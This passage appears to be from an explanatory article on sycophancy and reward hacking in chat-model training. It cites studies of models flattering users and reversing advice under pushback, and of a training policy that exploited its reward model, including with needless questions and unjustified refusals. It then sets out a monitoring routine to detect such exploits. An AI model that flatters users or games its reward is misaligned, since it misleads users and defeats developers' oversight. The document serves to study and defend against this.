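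Paid raters can have the same weakness. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written flattering reply over a correct one. The paper also describes a study which found that, in 48 per cent of cases, 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took, and that preference datasets rewarded this kind of behaviour.

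A scorer can pass a demanding accuracy test and still give rising scores to worsening conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates of a chatbot, its predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.95. The reactions also correlated with whether users kept returning. But the paper warns that the reward model mainly captures positive tone, and recommends combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Nie and colleagues kept their thumbs-up model out of reinforcement learning because it undervalued clarifying questions.

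Flattery is a particular danger in long conversations because users can push back. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a 2025 finding by Kim and Khashabi that an objection sways models more when it comes as the user's next message than when the model evaluates both positions together. If the fern's owner replied that she always lets her plants dry out, a flattering assistant might contradict its own advice to agree with her, and she might give it a thumbs-up.

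A developer can test for this by running the same conversation twice and changing only the user's stated opinion. If the watering advice changes too, the assistant is following her opinion rather than the facts about ferns.

### Keeping people in the loop

Reflection uses people to set the standard for its automatic scorers and to check whether training has moved away from that standard. Every two weeks, it collects new labels for how the latest versions of its model and comparable outside models reply to 200 to 300 prompts. Annotators rate each reply on nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone, and compare it with a reply from another model. Five people label each pair, and the final label is the average of the three labels that agree most closely.

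Early on, people's overall preference depended most on whether a reply covered the whole request. As the model improved, staying focused mattered more. A scorer calibrated only on the early labels would have kept rewarding extra coverage after people had started to find the replies too long.

A generative reward model produces the reward by comparing the policy's reply with a fixed reply from another model and choosing one of five verdicts, from strongly worse to strongly better. Reflection tried scoring each reply separately, but the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the range, so they barely distinguished good replies from bad ones.

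The first version of this training peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The second levelled off early. By the final version, Reflection had switched to stronger judges and better comparison replies, and had fixed some of the exploits. Two extra graders penalised faults such as needless follow-up questions, praise for the model's own answer and unjustified refusals. Each penalty's weight depended on how often the grader was right according to human labels. Dynalize instead deducts half a point for every fault, however reliable its judge is at detecting it.

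Reflection also trained a separate judge to predict how people would compare its finished model, Beam, with others. The judge predicted that people would prefer Beam to GLM 5.2 in 56.5 per cent of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3 per cent. If the raters compared replies to about 250 prompts, as in the regular batches, the margin of error was about six points, so the match was partly luck.

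This is strong evidence for single replies, but Reflection cut every conversation in this part of its training to the first user message. The reward model therefore never had to detect contradictions between turns or habits that become tiresome by the tenth turn. Reflection separately trained its LLM to follow instructions across several turns, using a judge that checked written requirements.

The same method could work for whole conversations, although each label would take longer. If five people each judged 250 conversations at five minutes per conversation, the work would take about 104 hours in total and cost about $2,100 at the $20 hourly rate used earlier.

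### A monitoring routine

Before training starts, the developer should save the starting model, set aside conversation openings that the policy will never train on, and decide when to stop. It also helps to score a few dozen groups of replies and compare the scores of replies with and without suspicious habits. Reflection's formula suggests that a habit will spread if replies that show it score higher, even if it is still rare.

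Checks every 20 to 25 steps, as in the rubric studies, are frequent enough to show a peak in runs of several hundred steps. Each check should use the same conversation openings, so that results don't improve just because the conversations are easier.

| What to plot | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The training score beside the score of a stronger judge from another model family | The stronger judge's score falls while the training score rises |
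| The share of newly earned credit that the stronger judge rejects | It grows from check to check |
| Reply length, questions per reply and the most common openings | One pattern spreads to most replies |
| The stronger judge's score for early and late turns separately | Late turns get worse while early ones improve |
| How often advice changes with the user's stated opinion | It changes more often than in the starting model |

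The policy must never train on the stronger judge's scores, because it would learn to exploit that judge too. These checks should also use a simulated user that the policy did not encounter in training, as Suh and colleagues recommend.

People should regularly read three kinds of conversations. A random sample shows what users will usually get. The highest-scoring conversations are the most likely to contain exploits, and those on which the two judges disagree most can show which judge is wrong. Reviewers should read several conversations from the same version together, because a habit such as saying "Okay" can't be seen in one reply. They also need the whole history, or they will miss faults like the one in the neighbour's note.

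Every few checks, people should also talk to the current version and the best earlier one without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. Two hundred comparisons are about enough to detect a 60 to 40 preference, and would cost £450 before fees at the £2.25 each that Petrova and colleagues paid.

A single fall in the stronger judge's score may be noise, because with 200 conversations a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points. A reasonable rule is to pause training when that score has fallen at two checks in a row while the training score has risen, or as soon as reviewers find a serious new fault in many conversations. The developer then has people compare the latest version with the one the stronger judge scored highest. The comparison uses new openings because the earlier version may have scored well partly by luck on the old ones.

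If people prefer the earlier version, the developer should return to it and correct the reward before training further. If they prefer the later version, the stronger judge's scores are probably wrong, and the developer should recalibrate it on the new labels before relying on it again.
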